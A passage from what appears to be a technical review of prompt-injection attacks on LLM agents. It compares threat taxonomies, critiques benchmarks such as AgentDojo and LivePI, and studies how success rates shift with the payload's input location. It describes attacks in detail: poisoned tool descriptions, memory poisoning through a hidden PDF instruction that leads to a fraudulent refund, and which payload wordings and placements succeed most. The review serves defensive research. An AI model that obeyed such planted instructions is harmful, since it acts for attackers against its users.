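Wang and colleagues' survey of prompt-injection research sorts attacks mainly by how the attacker produces the payload. Of the 37 attack papers they analysed, 23 used heuristic methods, such as hand-written templates, and 14 used automated optimisation. The survey also records each attack's route, target, goal, required access and visibility. For example, 28 attacks needed no access to the model's internals, and 27 disguised or hid the payload.

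In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide injection attacks into direct, indirect and supply-chain routes. They classify the corresponding inputs by trust, with system and user prompts as trusted, tool outputs as untrusted, and retrieved or training data as partially trusted.

Chu argues that classifying attacks by type does not show a designer where to put a defence. PoisonedRAG, a jailbreak that spreads between agents, and a string of characters optimised against a model's weights can all count as prompt injection in OWASP's lists, but they need different defences. Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model instead divides an agent into seven layers:

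| Layer | What the system trusts there | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation | The model's training | Backdoor in the model's weights |
| L2 Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | Hijacked plan |
| L3 Memory | Retrieved passages and saved notes | Poisoned note |
| L4 Tool execution | Tool outputs | Indirect prompt injection |
| L5 Coordination | Other agents' messages | Injection that spreads between agents |
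| L6 Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | Poisoned tool description |
| L7 Governance | Logs of what the agent did | Harm that nobody can trace |

Chu also classifies attacks by the time between planting the payload and causing harm. A T1 attack works within one call to the model, a T2 attack within one session, and a T3 attack across sessions through persistent memory. T4 covers delays not bounded by sessions, such as a dormant backdoor in a model's weights or gradual drift with no payload.

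The model describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An attacker can be an outsider, a partly trusted participant such as a user, or someone in the supply chain. A customer who sends one hostile ticket would be an outsider with black-box knowledge, an integrity goal and one-shot persistence. A full specification of attacker control would also state exactly which field and how much text the customer can change.

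### Five cases under five schemes

The support assistant could encounter each of the following cases:

- Staff paste a customer's false refund rule into the company wiki.
- The refund provider writes hostile instructions in its tool's description.
- The research agent repeats a web page's instruction in its report.
- A stranger writes to a group chat that the assistant reads.
- The assistant saves a false note after opening a hostile ticket.

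The table shows the closest categories for each case. Many entries are interpretations, because the schemes do not name every case.

| Case | NIST | Wang and colleagues | OWASP's agentic list | MITRE ATLAS | Chu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned wiki page | Resource control; indirect injection | Supply-chain injection if a search returns it, indirect if a tool fetches it | ASI01 or ASI06 | Retrieval-store poisoning, then prompt injection | L3 if a search returns it, L4 if a tool fetches it |
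| Hostile tool description | Resource control; indirect injection | No clear category | ASI04 | Supply-chain compromise, then prompt injection | L6 |
| Hijacked sub-agent's report | Resource control; indirect injection | Indirect injection | ASI01, ASI07 or ASI08 | Prompt injection | L4, then L5 |
| Stranger's group-chat message | Between direct and indirect injection | Direct or indirect injection | ASI01 | Prompt injection, possibly thread injection | L4 |
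| False memory entry | Resource control; indirect injection | Indirect injection | ASI06 | Prompt injection, then memory manipulation | L4, then L3; T3 |

NIST groups nearly all the cases together, which works for counting third-party attacks but gives little guidance to a team fixing the vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues split the wiki case by how the page reaches the model. They class the same customer's text as a supply-chain injection when it comes from the search index, but as an indirect injection when the assistant opens the page with a browsing tool. The trust level also changes, from partially trusted to untrusted.

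The tool description doesn't fit any of the survey's three input types. It reaches the model before any tool call, so it isn't a tool output, and it is neither a retrieved document nor training data. It often sits beside the system prompt, which the survey calls trusted, but an outside company wrote it. Vassilev and colleagues mention third-party plugins as supply-chain dependencies, but they name only data and model poisoning as supply-chain attacks, so the description fits better under indirect injection.

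The group-chat message falls between NIST's categories of direct and indirect injection. The stranger is not the primary user but, unlike the third party in an indirect attack, can send text straight to the assistant. Wang and colleagues define direct injection as malicious user input, so their classification of the message depends on whether "user" means the role label in the context or the person the assistant works for.

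### What the label means for the fix

Classifying the sub-agent's report as a goal hijack (ASI01) is more helpful than classifying it as insecure communication (ASI07), because it directs attention to the instruction in the report. A team that chose ASI07 would probably sign and authenticate messages, two of the measures that Sotiropoulos recommends. These measures would not stop the attack, because the real research agent sent the report.

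OWASP's label for the GitHub attack could lead to a similar mistake. The launch announcement lists the attack under supply-chain vulnerabilities, for which Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests and fixed versions. But in Invariant Labs' demonstration, the server was genuine and a stranger had written the hostile issue, so signing the server would not have prevented the attack. MCP06 would be a better label, since the payload was in the content the tool returned.

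A single label can also cover two attacks that need different fixes. Chu describes the Postmark case as poisoned tool descriptions and places it in the ecosystem layer. The layer fits, since the package came from a malicious supplier. But the attack was in the package's code, so a fix for poisoned descriptions would not have helped.

Chu's comparison with OWASP also uses an old label, assigning the Postmark case to "LLM07: Insecure Plugin Design". In OWASP's 2025 list, LLM07 is system prompt leakage. The argument that different attacks can share a label still holds, but this example doesn't show that the newer lists would lead someone to the wrong fix.

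The best fix for the group-chat message may be to remove the stranger from the chat. Vassilev and colleagues discuss banning malicious users as a response to direct attacks. A team that classifies the message as indirect injection might focus on filtering tool outputs, which would not help if the software delivers chat messages under the "user" role.

Even the right category can be too broad, as the false refund rule in the wiki shows. NIST suggests filtering instructions out of third-party data as one defence against indirect injection. The false rule would pass such a filter if it were worded as a fact, like the texts planted in PoisonedRAG. Preventing staff from copying customers' claims into policy pages would keep it out. The analyst finds that fix by asking who can write to the wiki.

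Chu proposes a much more general fix for the tool layer. After reviewing the 27 assignments of papers to that layer, Chu concludes that every documented attack happens because tool outputs enter the model's context without a mark showing how far to trust them. This explanation fits the support assistant's tickets and web pages. But under the same layer, Chu also discusses agents that break into other people's software. In one such study, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities in a test set. The attacker used the agent to carry out the attack, so marking its tool outputs as untrusted would not have prevented it.

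### Can a defence at one layer detect an attack at another?

Chu's central theoretical claim is that defences do not transfer between layers. Let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the representation that layer *i* works with, such as tool outputs at L4 or stored memory at L3. The proposition makes three assumptions:

- The layers' representations do not overlap: *R<sub>i</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>j</sub>* = ∅ whenever *i* ≠ *j*.
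- The defence *d* reads only *R<sub>i</sub>*.
- The attack *a* introduces its payload only in *R<sub>j</sub>*.

It concludes that adding the defence makes no difference to the chance of detecting or blocking the attack:

P(detect or block *a*, with *d*) = P(detect or block *a*, without *d*)

The proof follows almost directly from the assumptions. The defence does not read the layer that contains the payload, so its input is the same with and without the attack. It therefore cannot react to the attack.

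The proof assumes that the payload causes no change in *R<sub>i</sub>*. This does not follow from *R<sub>i</sub>* and *R<sub>j</sub>* not overlapping, because one representation can still influence the other. For example, a tool output and a saved note are different pieces of data, but the agent may write the note after reading the output.

In Chu's example, a customer attaches a PDF to a help-desk ticket, with tiny text that tells the agent to remember a false rule about approving refunds above $500. The agent saves the rule, retrieves it six weeks later while handling another request, and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The payload enters through the tool layer and then moves to the memory layer.

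A memory filter could detect the false rule before the agent saves it, even if the attacker wrote only to the PDF and the filter never reads it. For example, with invented numbers, if the filter flags 1% of ordinary notes and 60% of notes containing false payment rules, a PDF that causes the agent to write such a rule would raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to 60%.

If the saved note counts as introducing the payload a second time, in memory, then the attack is not confined to one layer and the proposition does not cover it. Chu accepts, in discussing the help-desk example, that the attack surfaces of memory and tools are "not orthogonal". The proposition is therefore weakest for attacks that cross layers, which Chu considers especially dangerous.

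It does usefully warn that, in the second session, a filter on tool outputs cannot inspect the payload again if the agent reads the note directly from memory. If the agent instead reads its memory by calling a search tool, the note arrives as a tool output and the filter could inspect it. Whether the stored text passes through that layer's defence therefore depends on how the developer built the memory.

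The best repair may be between two layers, as in the case of MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes how a user copied a code repository to their computer, asked the agent for help and approved its suggestion to install missing packages. The payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that can affect later interactions. It also influenced the system prompt, so it could steer the agent in other projects and after a restart.

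OWASP classifies MemoryTrap as memory poisoning (ASI06), although the attack began with a repository and a package installation. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by no longer putting users' memories in the system prompt. This removed the high-authority path that Cisco had identified, without requiring a filter to recognise hostile text. It would not by itself remove a malicious package or undo changes to the hooks. A team that looked only at where the attack began might have fixed the package installation and left the memory path open.

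### How much research covers each layer?

Chu used the seven layers and four time classes to look for gaps in research. Chu assigned 116 papers to the resulting 28 cells, making 144 assignments in total because some papers belonged in more than one cell. Only nine assignments (6.3%) combined one of the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with one of the two slowest time classes. The cell for T4 attacks on the ecosystem layer was empty.

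Chu did all the coding for these counts, did not measure how far a second coder would agree, and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster time class, which would tend to move papers out of the zone that Chu found to be neglected. Chu also relaxed the citation requirement for 26 recent papers because they addressed little-studied areas, which would tend to have the opposite effect.

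The figure is also low because researchers have paid less attention to higher layers and to slow attacks overall. The top three layers received 38 of the 144 assignments, and the two slowest time classes received 39. If layer and timing were unrelated, the zone would contain about 38 × 39 / 144, or 10 assignments. It contains nine, so the counts don't suggest an additional gap for slow attacks at the higher layers.

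Chu calls the zone's threats the most severe and concludes that more severe threats get less research. The examples do not fully support this, because one of them, long-term memory corruption, belongs in the memory layer, which is outside the zone. The counts are better evidence of where researchers have published than of which attacks would do the most damage.

### Choosing a scheme

NIST's terms are best for describing what an attacker can do and comparing that with attacks on other kinds of AI. They are also the least tied to any particular agent design. The survey by Wang and colleagues is more useful for choosing test payloads, because it separates hand-written attacks from optimised ones and records how much access each requires.

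OWASP's agentic list is the most practical choice for a developer's first security review. It includes harms that an inventory of inputs can miss, such as stolen credentials and misplaced trust by employees. Its categories overlap, so two teams could file the same incident under different headings, which makes the list a poor basis for statistics. ATLAS is better for recording an incident whose steps matter, such as a poisoned package that leads to a false memory and then to a data leak.

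Chu's model is most useful for deciding where to place defences and whether a test must continue into a later session. An analyst should record every layer the payload crosses, because labelling it with a single layer would leave out the connections between layers, where a fix might work best.

None of these schemes requires the analyst to name the exact input and everyone who can write to it, so an incident record should list those first. For the research agent's report, the record could read: "Control point: web page, repeated in the research agent's report. Writer: site owner. NIST: resource control, integrity. OWASP: ASI01 (2025 list). Chu: L4 to L5, T2." The repair team can use the first two entries to decide where to look and the other three to compare the incident with published cases.

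## Which inputs do benchmarks let the attacker control?

A benchmark score, like an incident record, should be reported with the control point and who could write to it. An attack success rate of 10% means something different if the attacker could only send email than if the attacker also wrote the tool descriptions. Benchmark designers decide what the attacker controls before any model runs, but the headline figure usually omits this.

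### Six designs

Six benchmarks and testing frameworks differ widely in what they let the attacker do. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows a model one prewritten tool response that already contains the attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent work through a task in a simulated environment. Agent Security Bench offers the agent a set of tools, some of them the attacker's. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) identifies serious flaws in Agent Security Bench.

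DoomArena (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adds attacks to existing tests of agents' abilities. DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap; Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes more than 50 simulated services and an automated attacker. LivePI (Zhao and colleagues) runs an agent on a real virtual machine with live test accounts.

| Benchmark | What the attacker may write | Added or replaced | Is delivery guaranteed? | Who chose the location |
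|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | One field of a tool's output, such as the text of a review | Fills the field | Yes | The researchers, with GPT-4's help |
| AgentDojo | Marked places in emails, files, web pages and other data | Usually added, but replaces needed data in some tasks | No, but the payload sits where the task should lead the agent | The researchers |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool outputs; the attacker also has tools of their own | Added | The attacker's tool is always on offer | The researchers |
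| DoomArena | Any component the tester marks as hostile | Depends on the attack | Depends on the test | The tester |
| DTap | Tool descriptions, skills and data such as email; also the user's prompt in direct attacks | Either | No, but each attack has worked on a stand-in agent | An automated attacker, within limits |
| LivePI | Group chats, email, a local file, an online tutorial, a code repository | A new item, or text added to an ordinary one | Nearly, because the user's request points to it | The researchers |

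Few benchmarks separately record whether the attacker's text reached the model. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) is an exception. It records whether the attacker's marker is still visible to the model after a defence has processed the text, which distinguishes cases where the model ignored the marker from cases where the defence removed it. The paper tests only two very small models, so its method is more useful than its success rates.

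### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

In one InjecAgent case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the only review, written by the attacker, is an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark combines 17 such requests with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has called the right tool, so the attack success rate (ASR) is conditional on that call.

An agent running on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attacker began with a stock phrase telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the same benchmark on GPT-4o, the rates were 8.3% without the phrase and 3.8% with it. They suspect that the phrase makes the attack too obviously malicious.

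Many later experiments build on AgentDojo, which marks places in each of its four environments where an outsider's words could plausibly appear. Each user task, such as paying a bill saved as a file, comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. The software finds every marked place that those calls would return, and the attack fills them all with the attacker's text. The agent then receives the user's request and decides for itself what to read.

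AgentDojo uses ordinary code to compare the environment before and after the run, checking whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the payload might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's task as a user's request, to check whether the agent can do it (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

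The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. For the office, Slack, travel and banking suites, the first version had

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 pairs

The office suite made up 38% of the overall score and Slack made up 17%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a version with 949 pairs, so overall rates from different versions may not be comparable.

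AgentDojo reports the attack success rate, which it calls "targeted", and two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user and attacker tasks in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

An attacker who fills every marked place on the expected path has more control than someone who sends a single email would have. But the attacker cannot choose where in a tool's output the payload appears. Payloads near the end worked best against GPT-4o, with success rates of up to 70%. A real attacker could sometimes place a payload there, for example if a tool sorts its results by date.

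The attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, perhaps because the attacker controls a large share of the tool outputs there. Wording mattered even more than position. With the locations unchanged, a payload written as a to-do item succeeded in 3.7% of cases and one posing as an important message from the user in 57.7%. (The paper's main results give 47.7% for the second payload.)

### Lost data and forced tools

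In several AgentDojo tasks, the payload replaces information that the agent needs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give the example of a bill in which the attacker's text replaces the items and amounts, so the agent cannot pay it even if it ignores the attacker. AgentDojo records this as a loss of utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of that utility as the success rate of "untargeted" attacks, so a model that resisted every injection could still appear to have been attacked successfully.

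Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved these payloads and also relaxed some scoring rules, such as one that failed an agent for sending an extra message. GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, but because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from moving the payloads. The flaw mainly affects utility, since the targeted rate still depends on whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

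An attacker with permission to edit the bill could destroy it without manipulating a model, so a test of prompt injection should count that harm separately.

Agent Security Bench has a flaw that inflates attack success rates. The agent splits each request into two subtasks and picks tools for each. The benchmark then adds an attacker's tool to both selections, whether or not the agent picked it, and counts any call to that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

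The original figure is closer to the risk after an agent has selected a hostile provider's tool. It is a poor estimate of how often text in a tool's output can hijack an agent. The calls are also weak evidence of harm, because some of the attacker's tools perform harmless operations.

### When the tester or the attacker picks the location

In DoomArena, the tester writes a short configuration that names the hostile component, the attack and the result that counts as success. The attack success rate can vary widely with the configuration. In a simulated airline's customer service, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases with a malicious user and 39.1% with a malicious product catalogue.

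These figures do not isolate the effect of the input, because the attack and the goal changed too. The malicious user tried to talk the agent into a refund, while the attack through the catalogue tried to steal personal details. The 2.7% figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same paper reports that the malicious user succeeded in 29.3% of cases with GPT-4o.

DTap lets an automated attacker choose where to attack. If the target agent never opens a planted email, the attacker can try a tool description instead. If the agent reads the email but refuses to follow it, the attacker can rewrite it. Each task limits the attacker to inputs that the researchers consider realistic, such as comments on a public website but not an internal ticketing system. That exclusion would not suit the support assistant, whose tickets contain whatever customers write.

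Chen and colleagues gave the attacker up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent running on GPT-5.1, kept the attacks that worked, and replayed them on other agents. The published rates therefore measure how often an attack that worked on the stand-in also works on another agent, and a random attempt would succeed less often. The selection may also raise the rates for agents that resemble the stand-in.

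Across 1,998 indirect attacks, the success rate ranged from 17.7% against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to 55.7% against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework. The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent, at 25.2%, but in its own results for indirect attacks, the rate for GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw was lower.

Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded far more often through skills (83.3%) than through data such as email (22.2%). However, there may be as few as 18 skill cases, because the paper's skill rates include 83.3%, 77.8%, 27.8% and 16.7%, all multiples of one eighteenth. The attacker also wrote a separate payload for each case, so experiments that move a fixed payload between inputs give a cleaner comparison.

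### LivePI and the mix of inputs

LivePI tests OpenClaw with working WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker tries to steal wallet files, turn off the firewall, run a hostile script, forward a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency.

The benchmark has 169 cases over seven inputs. Email, a local document and an online tutorial have 50 cases each, which combine ten ways of wording or disguising the attack with five goals. The three group chats have five cases each, one per goal, and the code repository has four. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

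| Input | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
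| All except group chats | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| Seven inputs, equal weight | – | 50.3% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |

Attacks on Opus 4.6, the best model, succeeded in 18 cases. Fifteen came through group chats, two through repositories and one through an email. Group chats account for 83% of the successes, or 8.9 percentage points of the model's 10.7% attack success rate.

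The published total depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Without group chats, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be 1.9%, and with equal weight on each input it would be 50.3%. Gemini's rate is 2.8 times Opus's in the published total, but it would be 12 times Opus's without group chats and 1.3 times with equal weights. The order of the five models stays the same in all three cases, but on email alone GPT-5.3-Codex does worst.

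The right mix of inputs depends on the user. If the support assistant reads no group chats, the retailer should ignore that row and look closely at email.

The rows also measure different weaknesses. The group-chat attacks were plain requests that the software passed to the model under the "user" role, which at least partly explains the uniform 100%. The repository attack hides its harmful behaviour in code that runs when the agent imports the package, so the model doesn't have to obey any planted instruction. With only four cases, 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 40%.

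In the local-document test, the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list in order, and the attacker has added an item to the list. He et al. would not count this as prompt injection, and GLM-5's 50% result may partly reflect the model following the user's instructions. The tutorial test is similar, since the user asks the agent to follow the setup steps.

LivePI's figures also have some uncertainty from scoring, because the judging model, GPT-5.3, belongs to the same family as one of the tested models.

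### Coding, browsing, computer use and tools

Developers often report resistance to prompt injection separately for each setting. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers attacks that adapt to the model in coding, computer-use and browser environments. It also reports results on ART, a benchmark built from a public competition with 1.8 million submissions. Most of ART is private to reduce misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to it. As a result, outsiders cannot fully check which inputs the attackers controlled.

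*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in more detail. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Participants could fill one fixed slot, such as a message field in a tool's output, a comment in code, or an advert on a screen. The slot was already in the agent's context, so the agent always received the attack. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final reply.

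The table compares the competition with DTap's indirect attacks. For computer use, it gives DTap's results on Windows.

| Setting | Competition, 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DTap | GPT-5.4, DTap | GPT-5.5, DTap | Gemini 3 Pro, DTap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Coding | 2.5% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 7.9% | 77.9% |
| Browser | – | 4.5% | 42.9% | 17.5% | 62.2% |
| Computer use | 3.1% | 7.7% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 13.9% |
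| All settings | 3.2% | 25.2% | 40.0% | 17.7% | 55.7% |

Coding was the safest setting in the competition, but in DTap it was the most dangerous of the three for every model shown except GPT-5.5. Differences in what the attacker controlled may explain part of this reversal. Participants in the competition could write only to places such as comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, while DTap's attacker could also use tool descriptions and skills. Another possible reason is that DTap's attacks had already worked once. An attack success rate for coding is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the inputs the attacker could write to.

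Individual models can also depart from the average. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The paper calls this the only exception to the general pattern, but it also reports a higher rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

The competition's overall success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates average over beginners' attempts and early drafts. Participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures. About 13% of the submissions succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues call the overall rates an upper bound on the risk from a single turn, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, but the averaging makes that doubtful.

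A patient attacker would care more about finding one attack that works. Participants found at least one against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

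Newer models may resist attacks better. On the full set of 2,679 sampled attacks, the success rate was 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had tuned these attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison probably favours it.

### Inputs that remain untested

Most of these tests focus on the email, files, web content and tool outputs in the support assistant's inventory. DTap and specialised benchmarks such as MCPTox also include tool descriptions. In InjecAgent, AgentDojo, LivePI, DTap and the later competition, the attacker has no separate control over another agent's report, a note from an earlier session, a summary of a long conversation, or an error message. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues covers attacks that persist across sessions.

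Benchmarks also rarely test short fields. Zhan and colleagues put the payload in the text of a review and treat the reviewer's name as unsuitable for one, so InjecAgent cannot show what a customer could do with a display name. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest extending AgentDojo with limits on a payload's length and format.

The benchmarks also lack large retrieval stores. The first version of AgentDojo contained only 136 kilobytes of data, so a planted document had few others to compete with. A high attack success rate on that version is weak evidence that a search over a company's whole archive would return the payload.

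AgentDojo also gives the agent only one task before clearing the context. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a payload could otherwise tell the agent to wait for a later request that needs the right tool. For example, if an employee kept one conversation open all day, a payload in a ticket the support assistant read in the morning could take effect when the employee asked for an unrelated refund in the afternoon.

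## How much do results change when the same text enters elsewhere?

Benchmarks that cover several inputs usually change the attacker's text along with the input. Sakib et al. and Guo et al. instead placed the same text in different inputs. Both found large differences between inputs, but the most dangerous input varied by model.

### Identical text in tool outputs and descriptions

Sakib and colleagues added an attacker's tool to the ordinary tools in the AgentDojo benchmark. They appended the payload either to the tool's description or to its output. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the code that checked for success stayed the same. They ran 13 models on the benchmark's four task sets (banking, Slack, travel and office work), for 6,830 attempts in total.

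The average attack success rate (ASR) was slightly higher when the payload was in tool outputs (37.5%) than in tool descriptions (31.5%). The payload presents the attacker's goal as a policy requirement that the agent must complete before the tool will work properly. That wording seems better suited to descriptions, because the model reads them before calling the tool and sees outputs only after the tool has run.

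Those averages hide much larger differences between models. The table gives the mean over the four task sets for eight of the 13:

| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
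| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |

Moving the payload from the tool output to the tool description changed its success rate most on the Slack tasks, where the rate fell from 96% to 4% against GPT-4.1 and rose from 20% to 98% against Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4, the change was largest on the travel tasks instead.

A statistical test confirms that the effect of moving the payload between the two inputs depends on the model. Sakib and colleagues fitted one regression in which the move had the same effect on every model and another in which the effect could vary between models. The second fitted far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036 on 12 degrees of freedom. The appendix gives 1,351.5 on 26 degrees of freedom for what appears to be the same comparison, but either figure strongly supports the same conclusion. The attacker's goal also mattered, and its effect varied between models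 even more than the effect of the input did.

### Ranking inversion

Buyers often use benchmark scores to choose between models, so Sakib and colleagues also counted how often the choice of input changes which of two models looks safer. They call this a ranking inversion. Let *r*<sub>out</sub> be a model's mean ASR for tool outputs and *r*<sub>desc</sub> its mean for descriptions. Models *a* and *b* swap order if

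(*r*<sub>out</sub>(*a*) − *r*<sub>out</sub>(*b*)) × (*r*<sub>desc</sub>(*a*) − *r*<sub>desc</sub>(*b*)) < 0

For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the product is

(54.9 − 8.8) × (6.8 − 74.6) = 46.1 × (−67.8) < 0

Gemini 3 Flash looks safer than GPT-4.1 by 46 percentage points in tests of tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 looks safer by 68 points in tests of descriptions. A retailer that tested only one of these inputs would therefore choose a different model for its support assistant depending on which one it tested. GPT-5.4 looks safer than Mistral Large on both inputs.

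Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs (44.9%) swapped order between the ranking for outputs and the ranking for descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the first ranking gave almost no information about the second. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order. Within individual task sets, the share of swapped pairs ranged from 38.5% for travel to 57.7% for office work.

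Gemini 3 Flash was in 11 of the 35 swaps. Without it and GPT-5.4, the two models that were much more vulnerable through descriptions, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) still swapped. The count treats small and large differences alike, so Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B count as a swap although their rates for outputs were only 0.2 points apart. The percentage across all pairs is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6% in the main text and 33.3% to 57.7% in the appendix.

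### The worst-case control point

An agent's worst-case control point is the tested one with the highest attack success rate (ASR). In this experiment, it was the tool output for GPT-4.1 and the tool description for Gemini 3 Flash. Testing only tool outputs therefore gives the correct worst-case ASR for GPT-4.1 but greatly underestimates it for Gemini 3 Flash.

Sakib and colleagues measured this hidden risk by subtracting the rate for outputs from the higher of the two rates. The mean across the 13 models was 9.1 points, but the median was 1.4. Five models had no hidden risk because outputs were their weaker input in every task set. Without Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points), the mean falls to 2.1 points. For most of these models, testing outputs alone would have come close to the worst-case rate.

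The two exceptions looked safest on outputs, where they were the only models with an ASR below 10%, but both were far above 10% for descriptions. If the limit were 20%, Ministral 3B would also pass on outputs, and it would be the only one of the three to pass on both inputs. Three models are too few to estimate how often a model with a low score on one input has a high score on another, but a low score on one input is a good reason to test another.

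Ranking models by their worst-case rate changes the order less. That ranking agreed with the ranking for outputs on 63 of the 78 pairs of models.

### Predicting which input is weaker

Sakib and colleagues tried to use results from other tasks to predict which input a tester should choose when able to examine only one. For each model, they set aside one task set, found which input had the higher average ASR on the other three, and used that input for the one set aside. Across 13 models and four task sets, they made 52 predictions.

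The method picked the weaker input in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). With ties counted the same way, always choosing outputs would have been right in 34 cases, only six fewer. Attacks on the inputs the method chose had an average success rate of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for always testing outputs and 46.5% for a tester who always knew the weaker input.

The intervals are wide because the effective sample is only 13 models. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 59.6% to 92.3%. Attack success rate (ASR) rose by 6.6 points (interval −1.5 to 18.2), so the true gain could be zero. The method was right every time for models with a consistent weakness, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. It was wrong all four times for Qwen3-32B, which was weaker on outputs in two task sets and on descriptions in the other two.

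Results for other models from the same company did not predict which input was weaker. When Sakib and colleagues tried to predict a model's weaker input without any data from its family, attacks through the chosen inputs succeeded 30.5% of the time, a lower rate than they would have found by always testing outputs.

Choosing an input by running a few attacks on both worked about as well as choosing from old results. The chosen inputs had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 44.1% with five pairs of attacks per model and task set, and 44.7% with ten pairs. For the support assistant, the retailer could run ten attacks through the refund tool's output and the same ten through its description, then run its remaining attacks through whichever input had the higher ASR.

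### Defences on both inputs

The choice of input can also change which defence looks best. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences with three models on the banking tasks. One repeats the user's request, spotlighting marks off tool outputs with delimiters, and the tool filter withholds tools from the model.

| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | User tasks completed |
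|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Someone who tested only tool outputs would conclude that repeating the request prevents over 40% of successful attacks. Repeating it didn't help against attacks in tool descriptions, where the success rate rose by 3.5 points, which may be noise. Sakib and colleagues also describe spotlighting as effective on tool outputs, but their figures show that it lowered attack success by only 0.7 points.

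The tool filter stopped every attack but made the agent much less useful. It probably worked because a tool hidden from the model cannot deliver text through either its output or its description. These three models were more vulnerable through descriptions than most, since the average rates for all 13 models on the banking tasks were 38.7% for outputs and 36.4% for descriptions. The remaining risk may therefore be quite different for other models.

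### Files, web pages and workplace tools

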